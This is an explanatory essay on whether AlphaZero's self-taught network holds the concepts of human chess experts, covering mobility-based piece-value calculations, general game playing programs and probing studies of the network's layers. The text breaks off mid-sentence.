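# Do game-playing AI systems learn the same concepts as human experts, and do the rules explain it?

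## What does it mean for a machine to share an expert's concepts?

In December 2017, the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Nobody showed it a human game or told it that a queen is worth more than a pawn, yet after four hours of training it played chess better than Stockfish, the reigning computer champion. When researchers later examined its neural network, they found traces of many ideas that chess teachers have long taught beginners.

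The reason the machine and the teachers agree is disputed. The rules of chess may more or less dictate these ideas, or only long experience of good play may produce them. The researchers may also have found human ideas because they were looking for them. Telling these possibilities apart requires some detail about how AlphaZero works and what an "idea" is in chess.

### How AlphaZero works

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a system with two parts, a neural network and a tree search. The network takes a position *s* and returns two things:

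(**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*)

Here **p** is the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible move, and *v* is the value function, which estimates the game's expected result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The input is a stack of 8×8 grids. One grid marks the squares where the player to move has pawns, another marks that player's knights, and so on for the six types of piece on each side. Other grids record castling rights, repeated positions and move counts. The input therefore distinguishes a queen from a pawn but doesn't encode their relative value.

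During training, AlphaZero's search runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows one path through the tree of possible continuations, favouring moves that earlier simulations seldom tried, that have a high probability under the policy, and that have led to good values so far. The network evaluates the position at the end of the path, and that value enters the averages for the moves along the way. The shares of visits that the moves receive then give a new set of move probabilities, **π**. These tend to be better than the network's original probabilities because they take account of what happens several moves later.

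DeepMind started the network from random parameters, so the first games were nonsense. But even a nonsensical game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and the rules settle which. Call that result *z*. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The squared term shrinks as the value function predicts results more accurately, and the middle term shrinks as the policy gets closer to the search's choices. The remaining term keeps the parameters small. No term rewards resemblance to human play. The improved network then plays new games, which supply more training data. For chess, this cycle took about nine hours and 44 million games on thousands of specialised chips.

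Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge of the games they built into their system. The network's layers match the grid of the board, the search uses the exact rules, the typical number of legal moves determines the amount of random exploration, and overlong games count as draws. Earlier self-taught chess programs started with far more built-in knowledge. NeuroChess began with 175 hand-written features of the position, and Giraffe with maps of where pieces could move and what attacked what. Finding a concept of mobility in Giraffe would not be much of a discovery, because its programmer supplied it.

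### What an expert's concept is, and how Stockfish 8 counts it

A chess player wins by checkmate, an attack on the king that the opponent cannot parry. Most positions are too many moves from checkmate for anyone to calculate the whole way, so players judge them by other features. The most basic is material, the total value of each side's remaining pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Mobility is the number of squares a side's pieces can move to. King safety is how well the king is protected from attack. A passed pawn is one that no opposing pawn can stop from reaching the far edge of the board, where it turns into a stronger piece, usually a queen. Piece values have no role in the rules of chess (Wikipedia, *Chess piece relative value*).

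In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for such ideas inside AlphaZero. They needed a definition that a computer could apply, so they defined a concept as any function, specified by a person in advance, that assigns a number to each position. For example, "has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, and "difference in pawns" gives a whole number. This definition is testable because it covers only what the expert concludes about each position. It leaves out how the expert reached that judgement and when the expert would overrule it.

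Many of their concepts came ready-made from Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero had beaten. Like other chess programs of its time, Stockfish 8 relied on an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without looking ahead. It has the form

*v*(*s*) = *w*₁φ₁(*s*) + *w*₂φ₂(*s*) + …

where each φ measures some feature of the position and each *w* is a weight. Take some invented numbers. White has a rook against Black's bishop, which is worth +2 pawns to White. Black's pieces are more mobile (−0.4) and White's king is draughty (−0.9), but White has a passed pawn (+0.3). The total is +1.0, so White stands better by about a pawn.

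The features can be elaborate. McGrath and colleagues describe a king-safety score that depends on the number and type of pieces attacking the squares around the king, the strength of its shelter and the number of pawns nearby, with a penalty if the king stands on a side of the board without pawns. A passed pawn earns a larger bonus the closer it gets to promotion. Many features have one score for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the program blends the two as pieces leave the board. A University of Vermont course page reproduces part of Stockfish's middlegame code without stating the version. Most lines of that code add one side's score for a feature and subtract the other side's.

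Experts chose the features, but the weights came from experience, through what Silver and colleagues describe as a mixture of manual and automatic tuning. The source code of another hand-written engine, hosted by the University of Tokyo, shows such adjustments. On a scale where a pawn is worth 100, the programmer raised the queen from 900 to 1000, according to a comment, and the knight from 300 to 325.

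The formula is also reliable only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, it puts one side nine points ahead, but that lead disappears when the other side recaptures. Stockfish therefore plays out pending captures at the end of each line it searches before applying the formula.

Stockfish 8 is obsolete as an engine, but it still has an advantage for research on concepts because its hand-written evaluation function divides chess knowledge into separate, named parts. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a neural network as an alternative to the hand-written function in 2020, and the developers removed that function altogether in version 16.1. AlphaZero's value function also turns a position into a number, but it has no named parts. Its main body is a stack of 20 blocks, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers.

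### What follows from the rules

The obvious explanation for any agreement is that humans and AlphaZero play the same game under the same rules. In one sense this is trivially right, because the rules determine every legal game and therefore the result of perfect play from every position. Every fact about chess strategy follows from a short definition: the value of a finished game is its result, and the value of any other position is that of the best move available, assuming that the opponent also chooses the best move.

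Nobody can calculate every line of chess to the end. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. A complete calculation would label each position only a win, a loss or a draw, with no category for "slightly better" or "a pawn up". Piece values are useful because no human or program can see to the end of the game.

McGrath and colleagues face a version of this problem when they ask what a neural network adds to its input. Strictly speaking, it adds no information, because everything it computes was already implicit in the position. But its layers can make that information available to an observer with limited computing power. An encrypted photograph, for example, contains the same information as the original but is useless to look at. The rules of chess similarly contain the worth of a queen, but not in a form that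 such an observer can easily use.

The claim that the rules predict a concept is substantial only if it means that a short calculation on the rules predicts it, without playing games or searching through replies. Counting the squares a rook attacks on an empty board (14, wherever the rook stands) qualifies, but playing a million games to see how often the side with an extra rook wins does not. The border is a little fuzzy, since checking whether a side could give mate on the next move already involves trying moves. One also has to choose the calculation before looking at the answer, because anyone with enough freedom to adjust the formula can make it produce a 9 for the queen.

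We can use "structure" to mean the regularities of competent play that follow from the rules but can't be read directly from them. King safety seems to be a good example. The rules make losing the king decisive, but you can't tell from reading them how much three pawns in front of a castled king are worth. That depends on what attackers can do to a king without those pawns, which you can only find out by playing or by searching through possible moves.

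### Where the agreement could come from

A shared concept could come from the learner's architecture and search, as well as from the rules and structure of the game. AlphaZero's network passes information only between neighbouring squares from one layer to the next, so it needs several layers to follow a bishop along a diagonal. Its search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so it helps if the network can detect that a queen is about to be captured. Stockfish's evaluation function needs that information less, because other code plays out the captures. Two equally strong programs could therefore have different concepts because they are built differently.

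Another possible source is the positions a system trained on. A network trained only on grandmaster games would have few examples of a player giving away a queen for nothing, and might misjudge the positions that follow. In self-play, this source is hard to separate from the structure of the game, because as AlphaZero improves, more of its training positions come from competent play.

Finally, the apparent agreement between machine and expert may result from how researchers measure it. They usually test for a concept with a probe, a simple model that they train to predict the concept from the network's internal activations. A probe can find only the concepts researchers choose to test, and McGrath and colleagues concede that their choice of Stockfish 8 as the standard of truth was arbitrary. People also disagree about whether the terms in Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function are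 human concepts. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, on the forum TalkChess, syzygy (2023) was surprised that anyone had ever considered such functions human-like. Another member replied that their terms correspond to the positional factors of Wilhelm Steinitz, the nineteenth-century world champion.

These explanations make different predictions, which can be tested by changing a rule of chess, by keeping the rules and changing the training, or by studying a game such as Go or Hex, in which all stones are alike and there are no piece values. (In Hex, two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board.) Each row below assumes that the shared concepts come from a single source.

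| Source of the shared concept | If one rule changes | If the rules stay but the training changes | If the game has no material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The concept shifts as the short calculation predicts, and stays put if the rule does not enter the calculation | No change | Agreement only on what a short calculation on that game yields |
| Structure of the game | The concept shifts with competent play, even where the short calculation predicts no shift | Strong systems agree however they trained; weak ones may lack the concept | Strong systems and experts still agree, on concepts peculiar to that game |
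| Learner | Different architectures respond differently to the same change | A new architecture or search brings new concepts, even at equal strength | Agreement depends on how well the network suits the game |
| Training positions | The concept shifts only if the system trains on positions from the new game | New positions bring new concepts, even with the same architecture | Agreement depends on how far the machine's positions resemble the experts' |
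| Measurement | The result follows the researcher's list of concepts, whatever the system has learned | Probes succeed about as well on weak or untrained networks | Agreement comes and goes with the choice of list and probe |

Changing a rule helps distinguish an explanation based on rules from one based on structure only where the two predict different results. For example, abolishing castling, the move that shelters the king near a corner, leaves every piece's ordinary moves unchanged, so counting the squares each piece can reach on an empty board gives the same piece values as before. If strong players of the new game weigh king safety or rooks differently, that count cannot explain the change. If the bishop could also step sideways, however, both explanations would predict a more valuable bishop, and the experiment would decide little unless the predicted increases differed in size.

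Games without material, such as Go, test the rules explanation in a different way. *Learning to Play* reports that no scientist managed to write down successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn their knowledge from games. Human experts nevertheless had plenty of concepts for Go. If self-taught Go programs share those concepts, a short calculation is unlikely to be the source. To test this, researchers would need to get a list of Go concepts elsewhere, because Stockfish 8 only provides one for chess.

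Real concepts probably have mixed origins, and the mix can vary from one concept to another. For example, the queen's high value could come mostly from the rules and king safety mostly from structure. The issue also extends beyond board games. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which claims that many different learners will find the same summaries of the world, would lead us to expect shared concepts to come from structure.

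### Three grades of sharing

Even with the sources separated, "AlphaZero shares the concept of material" can mean several things. The weakest is that AlphaZero and the expert evaluate positions alike. McGrath and colleagues tested this by predicting AlphaZero's value function from the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The fitted weights act as piece values, which can be compared with the conventional 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9. But two players can agree about who is winning and reach that judgment in very different ways. An endgame tablebase, a database that stores the best move for every position with up to six or so pieces, evaluates those positions perfectly without any concept of a passed pawn.

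A stronger claim is that the network contains the same information. Probes can test this, but a successful probe may show very little, because the board position already contains all the information a probe could find. For example, the number of queens is easy to read straight from the input. McGrath and colleagues therefore compare probes on the network's inner layers with probes on the raw input, and with probes for random numbers that correspond to no concept. A probe that does much better on the inner layers suggests that the network has computed something, but this may be a closely related concept that correlates with the human one in the test positions.

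The strongest claim is that the network uses the concept to choose its moves. A network could do this and still evaluate positions differently from an expert, just as two grandmasters can both decide by king safety but disagree about who stands better because they give it different weight. The claim does require that changing the concept, and nothing else, changes the choice of move, but it is rarely possible to change only one concept in a chess position. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from an attacking piece. Moving the queen out of danger leaves the king in check, so "the queen can be captured" cannot become false without "the king is in check" becoming true. An experimenter can alter the network's internal activations instead, but this may put the network into a state that no real position produces, where its choice of move may be meaningless.

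## How much expert knowledge can be calculated from the rules alone?

Piece values are a good test of whether the rules explain the concepts that AI systems and human experts share. The rules of chess don't include piece values, but every strong player uses them, and people have been trying to calculate them for more than two hundred years. If a short calculation from the rules gave the conventional values, it would not be very surprising that AlphaZero and chess teachers agree on the queen's value.

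### Where the conventional values come from

The conventional scale is younger than it looks. Winter, in *The Value of the Chess Pieces*, quotes the chess historian Robert John McCrary, who traced it to a 1942 book by the American grandmaster Reuben Fine. Fine based his numbers partly on practice and partly on which pieces can force checkmate with only their own king to help. (A rook can, but a single bishop or knight can't.)

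Peter Pratt included a chapter on piece values, "Scale of Powers", in his 1803 edition of Philidor's *Studies of chess*, and advertised it in the preface as a new branch of theory. By 1817 he had written 40 pages of mathematics and calculated values of 3.05 for the knight, 3.5 for the bishop, 5.48 for the rook and 9.94 for the queen. Later authors, including Steinitz, reprinted these figures without rounding them. In 1905 Emanuel Lasker, then world champion, described two mathematical methods but set them aside. His own scale gave 6 for a pawn, 17 for a knight or bishop, 24 for a rook and 47 for a queen, which he said came from his experience in hard-fought games.

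McCrary thinks that Pratt's figures eventually became the modern scale. If Pratt's calculations relied on mobility, as seems likely, then using mobility to reproduce the modern scale is circular and proves very little. A fair test needs values derived from game results.

Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, provides some. Pav took about three million games between people on Lichess, a free chess server, picked one position from each, and fitted an equation of this form:

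log(odds that White wins) = *a* + *b* × (difference in ratings) + *c* × (difference in pawns) + *d* × (difference in knights) + …

The rating term controls for player strength, because stronger players win more material and would also win more games without the extra material. Dividing each piece's coefficient by the pawn's gives 2.9 for the knight, 3.2 for the bishop, 4.6 for the rook and 9.6 for the queen. These values are fairly close to Fine's whole numbers.

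The figures above hide a lot of variation, though. They leave out positions where the next move was a capture. Including those positions lowers the queen's value from 9.6 pawns to about 8.0, because the count then includes pieces that are about to be captured. The sampling error on the queen's coefficient is below 1%, so the choice of positions matters far more than the number of games. Pav's brief experiments with Stockfish playing itself also produced different piece values. A calculation that comes within about 10% of the conventional scale is therefore about as close as anyone could expect.

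### Counting squares on an empty board

The simplest calculation is the average number of moves a piece has on an empty board, taken over all 64 squares. Betza (1996), in *Footnote*, does this for the knight. By symmetry, it is enough to count the moves from the 16 squares in one quarter of the board. The knight has 2 moves from the corner and 8 from squares near the middle, and the total for the 16 squares is 84, so the average is 84/16 = 5.25.

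A rook has 14 moves from anywhere. A bishop has 7 moves from each of the 28 squares on the edge, 9 from the next ring of 20, 11 from the ring of 12 inside that, and 13 from the four central squares:

(28×7 + 20×9 + 12×11 + 4×13) / 64 = 560/64 = 8.75

The queen combines the moves of the rook and the bishop, so it gets 22.75. If we set the knight at 3, the ratios of knight, bishop, rook and queen are exactly 3 : 5 : 8 : 13. (These are consecutive Fibonacci numbers, which seems to be a coincidence.)

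Several people have derived these ratios in different ways. In 1876 the English mathematician H. M. Taylor asked how often a piece gives check if it and the enemy king are placed on random squares of an otherwise empty board. Koetke (1977), in *Creative Chess*, asks the same question in an article for computer hobbyists and gets 1/12 for the knight, 5/36 for the bishop, 2/9 for the rook and 13/36 for the queen. These are the average mobilities divided by 63, the number of squares left for the king. Feys (2026), in *The Arithmetic of Chess Piece Strength on the $n \times n$ Board*, defines a piece's strength as the chance that a move between two random squares is legal for it. This is the same quantity, apart from a different convention for the bishop.

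The count matches conventional values quite well for pieces that move a short distance. The Chess Variant Pages' *About the Values of Chess Pieces* compares it with conventional scales, setting the knight at 5.25 on all of them. The count gives the king 6.56, compared with 7.00 on the standard scale, but it gives the rook 14.00, compared with 8.75. Relative to the knight, the count overvalues the bishop by 67%, the rook by 60% and the queen by 44%.

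### Putting the other pieces back

The most likely problem is that the calculation assumes an empty board, where a rook has 14 moves. In a real game it has fewer, because pawns are in the way. In the mid-1970s Ralph Betza, an inventor of chess variants, worked out a correction, which he explains in The Chess Variant Pages' *A Better Way to Calculate Mobility*.

Suppose that each square is empty with probability *p*, independently of the others. A rook always reaches the first square along a line, in the sense that it can move there, capture an enemy there or defend a friend there. It reaches the second square only if the first is empty, which has probability *p*, and the third only if the first two are empty, which has probability *p*². A line of *n* squares therefore gives it, on average,

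1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *p*ⁿ)/(1 − *p*)

squares. At *p* = 0.7, a line of seven squares is worth only 3.06. A rook in the corner has two such lines, so it reaches about 6.1 squares, while a rook near the centre, with two lines of three squares and two of four, reaches about 9.4. The correction thus gives the rook a reason to prefer the centre, which it lacks on an empty board. Knights jump over other pieces, so their average stays at 5.25.

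Averaging over all 64 starting squares gives

Rook: (7 + 6*p* + 5*p*² + 4*p*³ + 3*p*⁴ + 2*p*⁵ + *p*⁶) / 2

Bishop: (49 + 36*p* + 25*p*² + 16*p*³ + 9*p*⁴ + 4*p*⁵ + *p*⁶) / 16

and the queen is again the sum of the two. The first three rows below are our own arithmetic from these formulas. The last row rescales Pav's coefficients so that the knight is 3.

| | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
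| Empty board (*p* = 1) | 3 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 13.0 |
| *p* = 0.7 | 3 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 3 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Conventional scale | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Pav, from results of games | 3 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 10.0 |

At *p* = 0.7, or about 19 pieces left on the board, the ratios are close to the conventional ones. This agreement alone does not establish that piece values follow from the rules.

Anyone could work out the order of the queen, rook and bishop from the rules, without seeing a game. Each term in the bishop's formula is smaller than the matching term in the rook's (49/16 against 7/2, 36/16 against 6/2, and so on), so the rook beats the bishop however crowded the board is. The queen beats both because its value is their sum. The knight's place is less secure, because the bishop beats it when *p* is above about 0.59 and loses to it below that.

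The sizes, however, depend on *p*. The rules specify one density, that of the starting position, where half the squares are empty. But *p* = 0.5 makes a rook barely better than a knight, and Betza calls the resulting values much too low. He reports that *p* = 0.68275 gives the right values for the rook and bishop, but teases any reader who thinks this settles the matter. In The Chess Variant Pages' *Empty-Board Average Random Mobility*, he describes choosing 0.69 to make the values come out right as "lying with numbers". He estimates that the method could be off by a third of a piece's value.

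No single *p* reproduces all the conventional piece values. By our arithmetic, *p* must be 0.59 to give the bishop its conventional value of 3, 0.75 to give the rook 5 and 0.78 to give the queen 9. These correspond to about 26, 16 and 14 pieces on the board.

A defender of the rules explanation could reasonably reply that *p* can be estimated from the rules. Chess starts with 32 pieces, captures only remove them, and the two kings always remain. Someone who had never seen a game might guess that the typical board is halfway between these extremes, with 17 pieces and *p* = 0.73. That gives 3 : 3.5 : 4.9 : 8.4, which is slightly better than the result at 0.7, without choosing *p* to fit the answer.

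But the halfway point is still a guess about how games are played. Players might agree to draws with most of the pieces still on the board, or nearly all the decisive moments might come in the endgame. Even for ordinary chess, experts disagree about which stage matters most. In The Chess Variant Pages' *Ideal Values and Practical Values (part 4)*, Betza defends a *p* between 2/3 and 0.7 because the opening and middlegame most often decide the game. Muller (2016), who has measured the values of many pieces on boards of different sizes, thinks the endgame value dominates, since the board will empty sooner or later. If he is right, the natural choice of *p* is much nearer 1, where the fit is very poor.

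### Does crowding explain the values?

Changes in piece values during a game offer a more direct check on the calculation. If crowding is what lowers the value of the long-range pieces, they should gain value relative to the knight as the board empties. Between *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 1, the bishop should rise from 2.7 to 5, the rook from 3.4 to 8 and the queen from 6.1 to 13.

Pav fitted separate values for different stages of the game, which makes the comparison possible. With the knight set at 3 throughout, the rook does rise, from 4.3 in positions ten to fifteen moves into the game to 4.9 in positions 45 to 50 moves in. But the bishop falls from 3.4 to 3.0, and the queen falls from 11.0 to 8.9. Two of the three pieces go the wrong way, and the third moves much less than it should. (Even the rook's rise isn't clean, because in still earlier positions it stands at 5.4.)

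The exact figures deserve limited weight because they come from amateurs' games, and a player who is a queen down after twelve moves has usually blundered. However, Muller reports that tests of ordinary pieces on nearly empty boards usually give values very similar to those for the opening, which is also hard to reconcile with the mobility calculation.

Betza's partial answer is that a rook in the opening is worth more than its current mobility suggests, because the player who keeps it can expect open lines later. This could explain why piece values change so little during the game, but not why the queen loses value relative to the knight as the board clears. The good fit at *p* = 0.7 therefore looks at least partly accidental.

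### Other ways of counting

The calculation involves other choices besides *p*. Koetke suggests ignoring any check that the king could answer by capturing the checking piece, which Taylor also tried. On an empty board, this excludes the squares right next to a rook, bishop or queen, but none of the knight's squares. Applied across the whole board, it gives values of 3 : 3.25 : 6 : 9.25 for the knight, bishop, rook and queen, without using *p*. The bishop and queen are closer to their conventional values than they were at *p* = 0.7, but the rook is 20% too high.

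It's hard to see why checking power should be the short calculation we were looking for. A piece spends most of the game doing things other than giving check, and nothing in the rules implies that safe checks are the right measure of its worth. Koetke also invites readers to redefine checking power "so you can produce the relative point values you've assumed", and with only three ratios to match, some definition was always likely to work.

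The bishop's calculated value depends heavily on how its moves are counted. A bishop always stays on squares of one colour, so Feys gives a single bishop only half of the 560 moves in the count above. With the knight set at 3, this makes the bishop worth 2.5, whereas the ordinary count makes it worth 5. Both counts follow correctly from the same rules, but the bishop is weaker than the knight under the first and stronger under the second.

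Longer calculations are possible without playing any games. A TalkChess post, *'ab-initio' piece values*, scores each square by the number of moves a piece has from it, plus a fraction α of the average score of the squares it can move to. Repeating the calculation until the scores settle accounts for where the piece could go in two moves, three moves and so on. On an empty board with α close to 1, the values for knight, bishop, rook and queen are in the ratio 3 : 4.6 : 7.0 : 11.5. This improves on the plain count because the score for a knight in the corner now includes the moves it would have after leaving. But the full method adds a second parameter for crowding, so its users have to choose two numbers.

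A fairer test is a piece whose value nobody had in mind when choosing the formula. The archbishop is an invented piece that moves like a bishop or a knight. Feys shows that on an empty 8×8 board it has exactly as many moves as a rook, 896 over the 64 starting squares. The crowded-board calculation, at *p* = 0.7, values it at 6.4, well above the rook's 4.6 and 1.6 below the queen. Games between computer programs put it less than a pawn below the queen. The crowded-board result is much closer to this than the empty-board one, but it is still off by about a pawn. It also places the archbishop well below a piece combining rook and knight, although the two turn out to be about equal. One suggested reason is that the archbishop attacks many pairs of neighbouring squares, so it can threaten a pawn and the square in front of it at the same time. The calculation doesn't take this into account because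 it totals the squares without considering which ones are next to each other.

### What the count leaves out

The king has an average of 6.56 moves, which gives it a value of 3.75 if the knight is worth 3. That is a fair estimate of its strength as a fighting piece, which Lasker put at about 3.5 on the same scale. But losing the king loses the game, so its overall value doesn't depend on how many squares it reaches. Mobility is also a poor guide to where the king should go. It has eight moves in the middle of the board and three in the corner, so maximising mobility would mean moving it to the centre at once. That is often a good idea in the endgame but usually a disaster in the middlegame.

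Pawns are hard to value by counting squares because they move straight ahead but capture diagonally. The nineteenth-century count that Pav describes gives the pawn 1.75, the average number of squares it attacks. When the values are scaled so that a knight is worth 3, a pawn is worth exactly 1. This matches the usual value only because the count ignores the pawn's forward move. The count also ignores promotion, which accounts for much of a pawn's value. Winter quotes an 1818 guide that rated a pawn at 8 for attack and defence alone, and at 15 with its chance of promotion included.

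Pav's data show the effect of promotion more precisely. An ordinary pawn is worth 56 rating points, on a scale where a knight is worth 195. A passed pawn one step from promotion is worth an extra 140, for a total of 196, about as much as a knight, even though it has gained no mobility. Early in the game, a passed pawn that has hardly advanced is worth slightly less than an ordinary one, probably because it is a target. A program could define "passed pawn" fairly easily from the rules, which cover both promotion and whether an enemy pawn can block the way. But it would need games to find out that the bonus starts below zero and rises to more than the value of two ordinary pawns.

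Adding up mobility makes a pair of bishops worth exactly twice as much as one bishop. Players generally think the pair is worth about half a pawn more than that, because each bishop covers the squares that the other can't reach. In a newsgroup exchange recorded by Elkies and Pell (1993), the mathematician Noam Elkies said that a single bishop is worth less than its raw mobility suggests because it is stuck on one colour. He mentioned the bishop's medieval ancestor, which jumped two squares diagonally and could reach only eight squares of the board. A short calculation can find these restrictions by tracing which squares a piece can eventually reach, but it is harder to say how much they reduce the piece's value.

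Adding up mobility also undervalues the queen relative to the rook and bishop. A queen's mobility equals that of a rook plus a bishop for any value of *p*, so adjusting the density cannot explain why the queen's conventional value of 9 exceeds the rook's 5 plus the bishop's 3. The gap is larger in Pav's fit, where the queen is worth 9.6 and the rook and bishop together are worth 7.8.

### Programs that read the rules

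Mobility is only one heuristic, and people chose it because they already knew it mattered in chess. In a stronger version of the rules explanation, a program would work out which features matter in an unfamiliar game from its rules alone. Several researchers have built programs that attempt this.

Barney Pell's Metagamer, from the early 1990s, played chess-like games, including chess, Chinese chess, shogi and draughts. It analysed a game's rules and built an evaluation function from general features such as mobility, threats of capture and progress towards promotion. It did not learn from experience. Pell reported that its piece values were qualitatively similar to those of experts, and that it played new games competitively the first time it played them. This is probably the best evidence that useful piece values can come from rules alone, although Pell chose the features with such games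 in mind.

Metagamer also had the weakness of assuming an otherwise empty board when it calculated fixed mobility values. In the newsgroup exchange, Pell explained that it therefore gave no fixed mobility value to pieces that move by hopping over others, because they have no moves when there is nothing to hop over. The program gave these pieces credit only for their mobility in the current position.

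From 2005, an annual competition in general game playing set a harder task. Programs received the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and had to start playing within minutes. Gregory Kuhlmann, Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas, wrote a player that searched the text of the rules for patterns typical of boards, pieces and counters. It used these to build candidate heuristics, such as the number of pieces of a certain type or the distance between two pieces. It tried both maximizing and minimizing each quantity, since in some games the aim is to lose pieces. Such quantities can include material in chess, but it is not obvious how they would capture the shelter that a row of pawns gives a king.

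James Clune's player, which won the first competition, looked for features among the expressions in the rules and used them to estimate each side's likely payoff and control of the game, and how close the game was to ending. It already went a little beyond reading the rules, because it sampled positions from random play to decide which features were stable enough to be useful.

Later winners went much further in that direction. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008 without constructing an evaluation function of this sort. It simulated many quick games from the current position and preferred the moves that led to good results. For a program facing an unknown game, even crude play was a better guide than analysing the text of the rules. The rules may still have contained better heuristics, since the time limits were tight and simulation did poorly in some chess-like games.

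More recent work combines the two. Ludii, a system developed at Maastricht University, describes hundreds of games in a common vocabulary of rules and equipment. In *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions* (2021), Matthew Stephenson and colleagues measured how well a set of general heuristics played the games in Ludii, then trained models to predict those results from the games' descriptions. The models can make predictions for a new game from its rules alone, but only after training on results from playing many other games. They also can only rate heuristics that people have already written, so they couldn't produce a heuristic for passed pawns from a description of chess.

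Language models don't have that restriction, because they can write new heuristics as computer code. Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues tried this in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). A language model turned a game's written rules and some sample games into a working simulator. It also wrote functions to estimate who was ahead, and a tree search used the simulator and these functions to choose moves. This system matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games, four of which were new.

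A good chess evaluation function from such a system would be very weak evidence that expert knowledge can be calculated from the rules, since language models have read many chess books. The new games are a cleaner test, but a model can still use ideas from similar games that people have written about. The search also makes up for a poor heuristic by looking further ahead, so the results don't show how much strategy the model worked out from the rules.

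## Does a self-taught chess system acquire human concepts?

Barney Pell supplied Metagamer's features, and Ludii's developers supplied its heuristics. AlphaZero learned without hand-written features or human games, so any expert concepts in its network can't have come from either. McGrath and colleagues, including Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, looked for such concepts and concluded that the network contains many of them. They published their report in 2021 and revised it in 2022. Their evidence comes from probes, a fit to the value function, and games between half-trained versions of the system.

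### Probing every layer

The researchers trained a new AlphaZero network for a million steps and saved copies of it, called checkpoints, along the way. They took positions from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of games between people. They trained most probes on about 100,000 of these positions and scored them on positions left out of the training.

Stockfish 8's evaluation function supplied 93 concepts, counting separate versions for each side and each stage of the game. The researchers programmed another 116, most of them more specific. These include forks, where one piece attacks two pieces of higher value at once, and pins, where a piece can't move without exposing its own king to attack. Others record whether a player can capture the enemy queen, or how many pawns have no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file.

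Each combination of concept, layer and checkpoint got its own probe. If **z** is the list of 16,384 activations at the end of a layer, the probe's estimate of the concept is

*ĉ* = **w** · **z** + *b*

and training chooses the weights **w** and the constant *b* to minimise

average of (*ĉ* − *c*)² + λ‖**w**‖₁

where *c* is the true value of the concept and ‖**w**‖₁ adds up the sizes of the weights. The second term pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to get by with a small share of the activations. The researchers kept the probe simple on purpose. A more powerful one could take the positions of the pieces and work out king safety by itself, and its success would then reveal nothing about AlphaZero. (Probes for yes-or-no concepts turn the same kind of sum into a probability.)

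The score is *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy similarly, so a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

The probes need a comparison with the untrained network, as well as with the raw input and random numbers, because even random layers mix the input in thousands of ways, and some of those mixtures might help by chance. Probes for random numbers scored zero everywhere. Every checkpoint was tested on the same positions, so a rise in a probe's score during training had to come from a change in the network.

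Stockfish 8's total score combines everything in its evaluation function. From 64,000 training steps onwards, probes after ten layers predicted this score with an *r*² above 0.75, so their typical error was less than half that of always guessing the average. The *r*² was very low early in training, began to climb after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. For many other concepts, *r*² started to rise at around 32,000 steps, only 3% of the way through training.

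In the trained network, probe scores typically rise over the first ten layers and then flatten. For concepts such as "the enemy queen can be captured", part of this rise comes from the architecture, because the earliest layers can detect only captures by nearby pieces. Scores for mate threats, where the opponent could give mate if it were their turn, keep improving throughout the network. The network therefore seems to look at least one move ahead by itself, even though AlphaZero has a tree search for that.

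Some concepts barely showed up, and most of them involve pawns. For example, players care how many of their pawns stand on the same colour of square as their bishop, because those pawns get in its way. The probe for this number did poorly even at its best layer. The researchers suspect their method is at fault, because there are more pawns than other pieces and a probe restricted to few activations may be unable to count them. That is plausible, so a low score doesn't show that AlphaZero lacks the concept.

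In well-trained networks, by contrast, the probes for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance scores do best in an early layer and much worse later on, so anyone who examined only the last layer would have missed this information. (Imbalance compares the two sides' mixtures of pieces, and rewards a pair of bishops, for example.) McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses the information for some intermediate step and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

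A second training run, starting from different random parameters, gave very similar results for the whole list, even though separate runs can end up playing different openings most often. The results are therefore unlikely to be a fluke. But both runs used the same architecture and search, so comparing them doesn't separate the game's influence from the learner's.

The comparison with the raw input is also less strict than it looks, as the results for simple material show. The difference in material is a weighted sum of the input, which adds 9 for every square with a friendly queen, subtracts 9 for every square with an enemy queen, and so on for the other pieces. An unrestricted linear probe could compute it perfectly from the raw board. The restricted probe can't, because it would need weights on hundreds of inputs, and its score improves only with training and depth. For this concept, the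 improvement shows that AlphaZero gathers the count into a few activations, but not that it has worked out anything difficult. King safety is a better test because no weighted sum of the input gives Stockfish's figure.

McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe scored White too highly, White could take Black's queen. The probe had apparently picked up AlphaZero's own evaluation, which has to allow for such captures because AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange. The researchers say this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried.

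### Piece values from the value function

Probes can't tell how a concept relates to the network's judgement of a position. For this, the researchers fitted AlphaZero's value function with the formula

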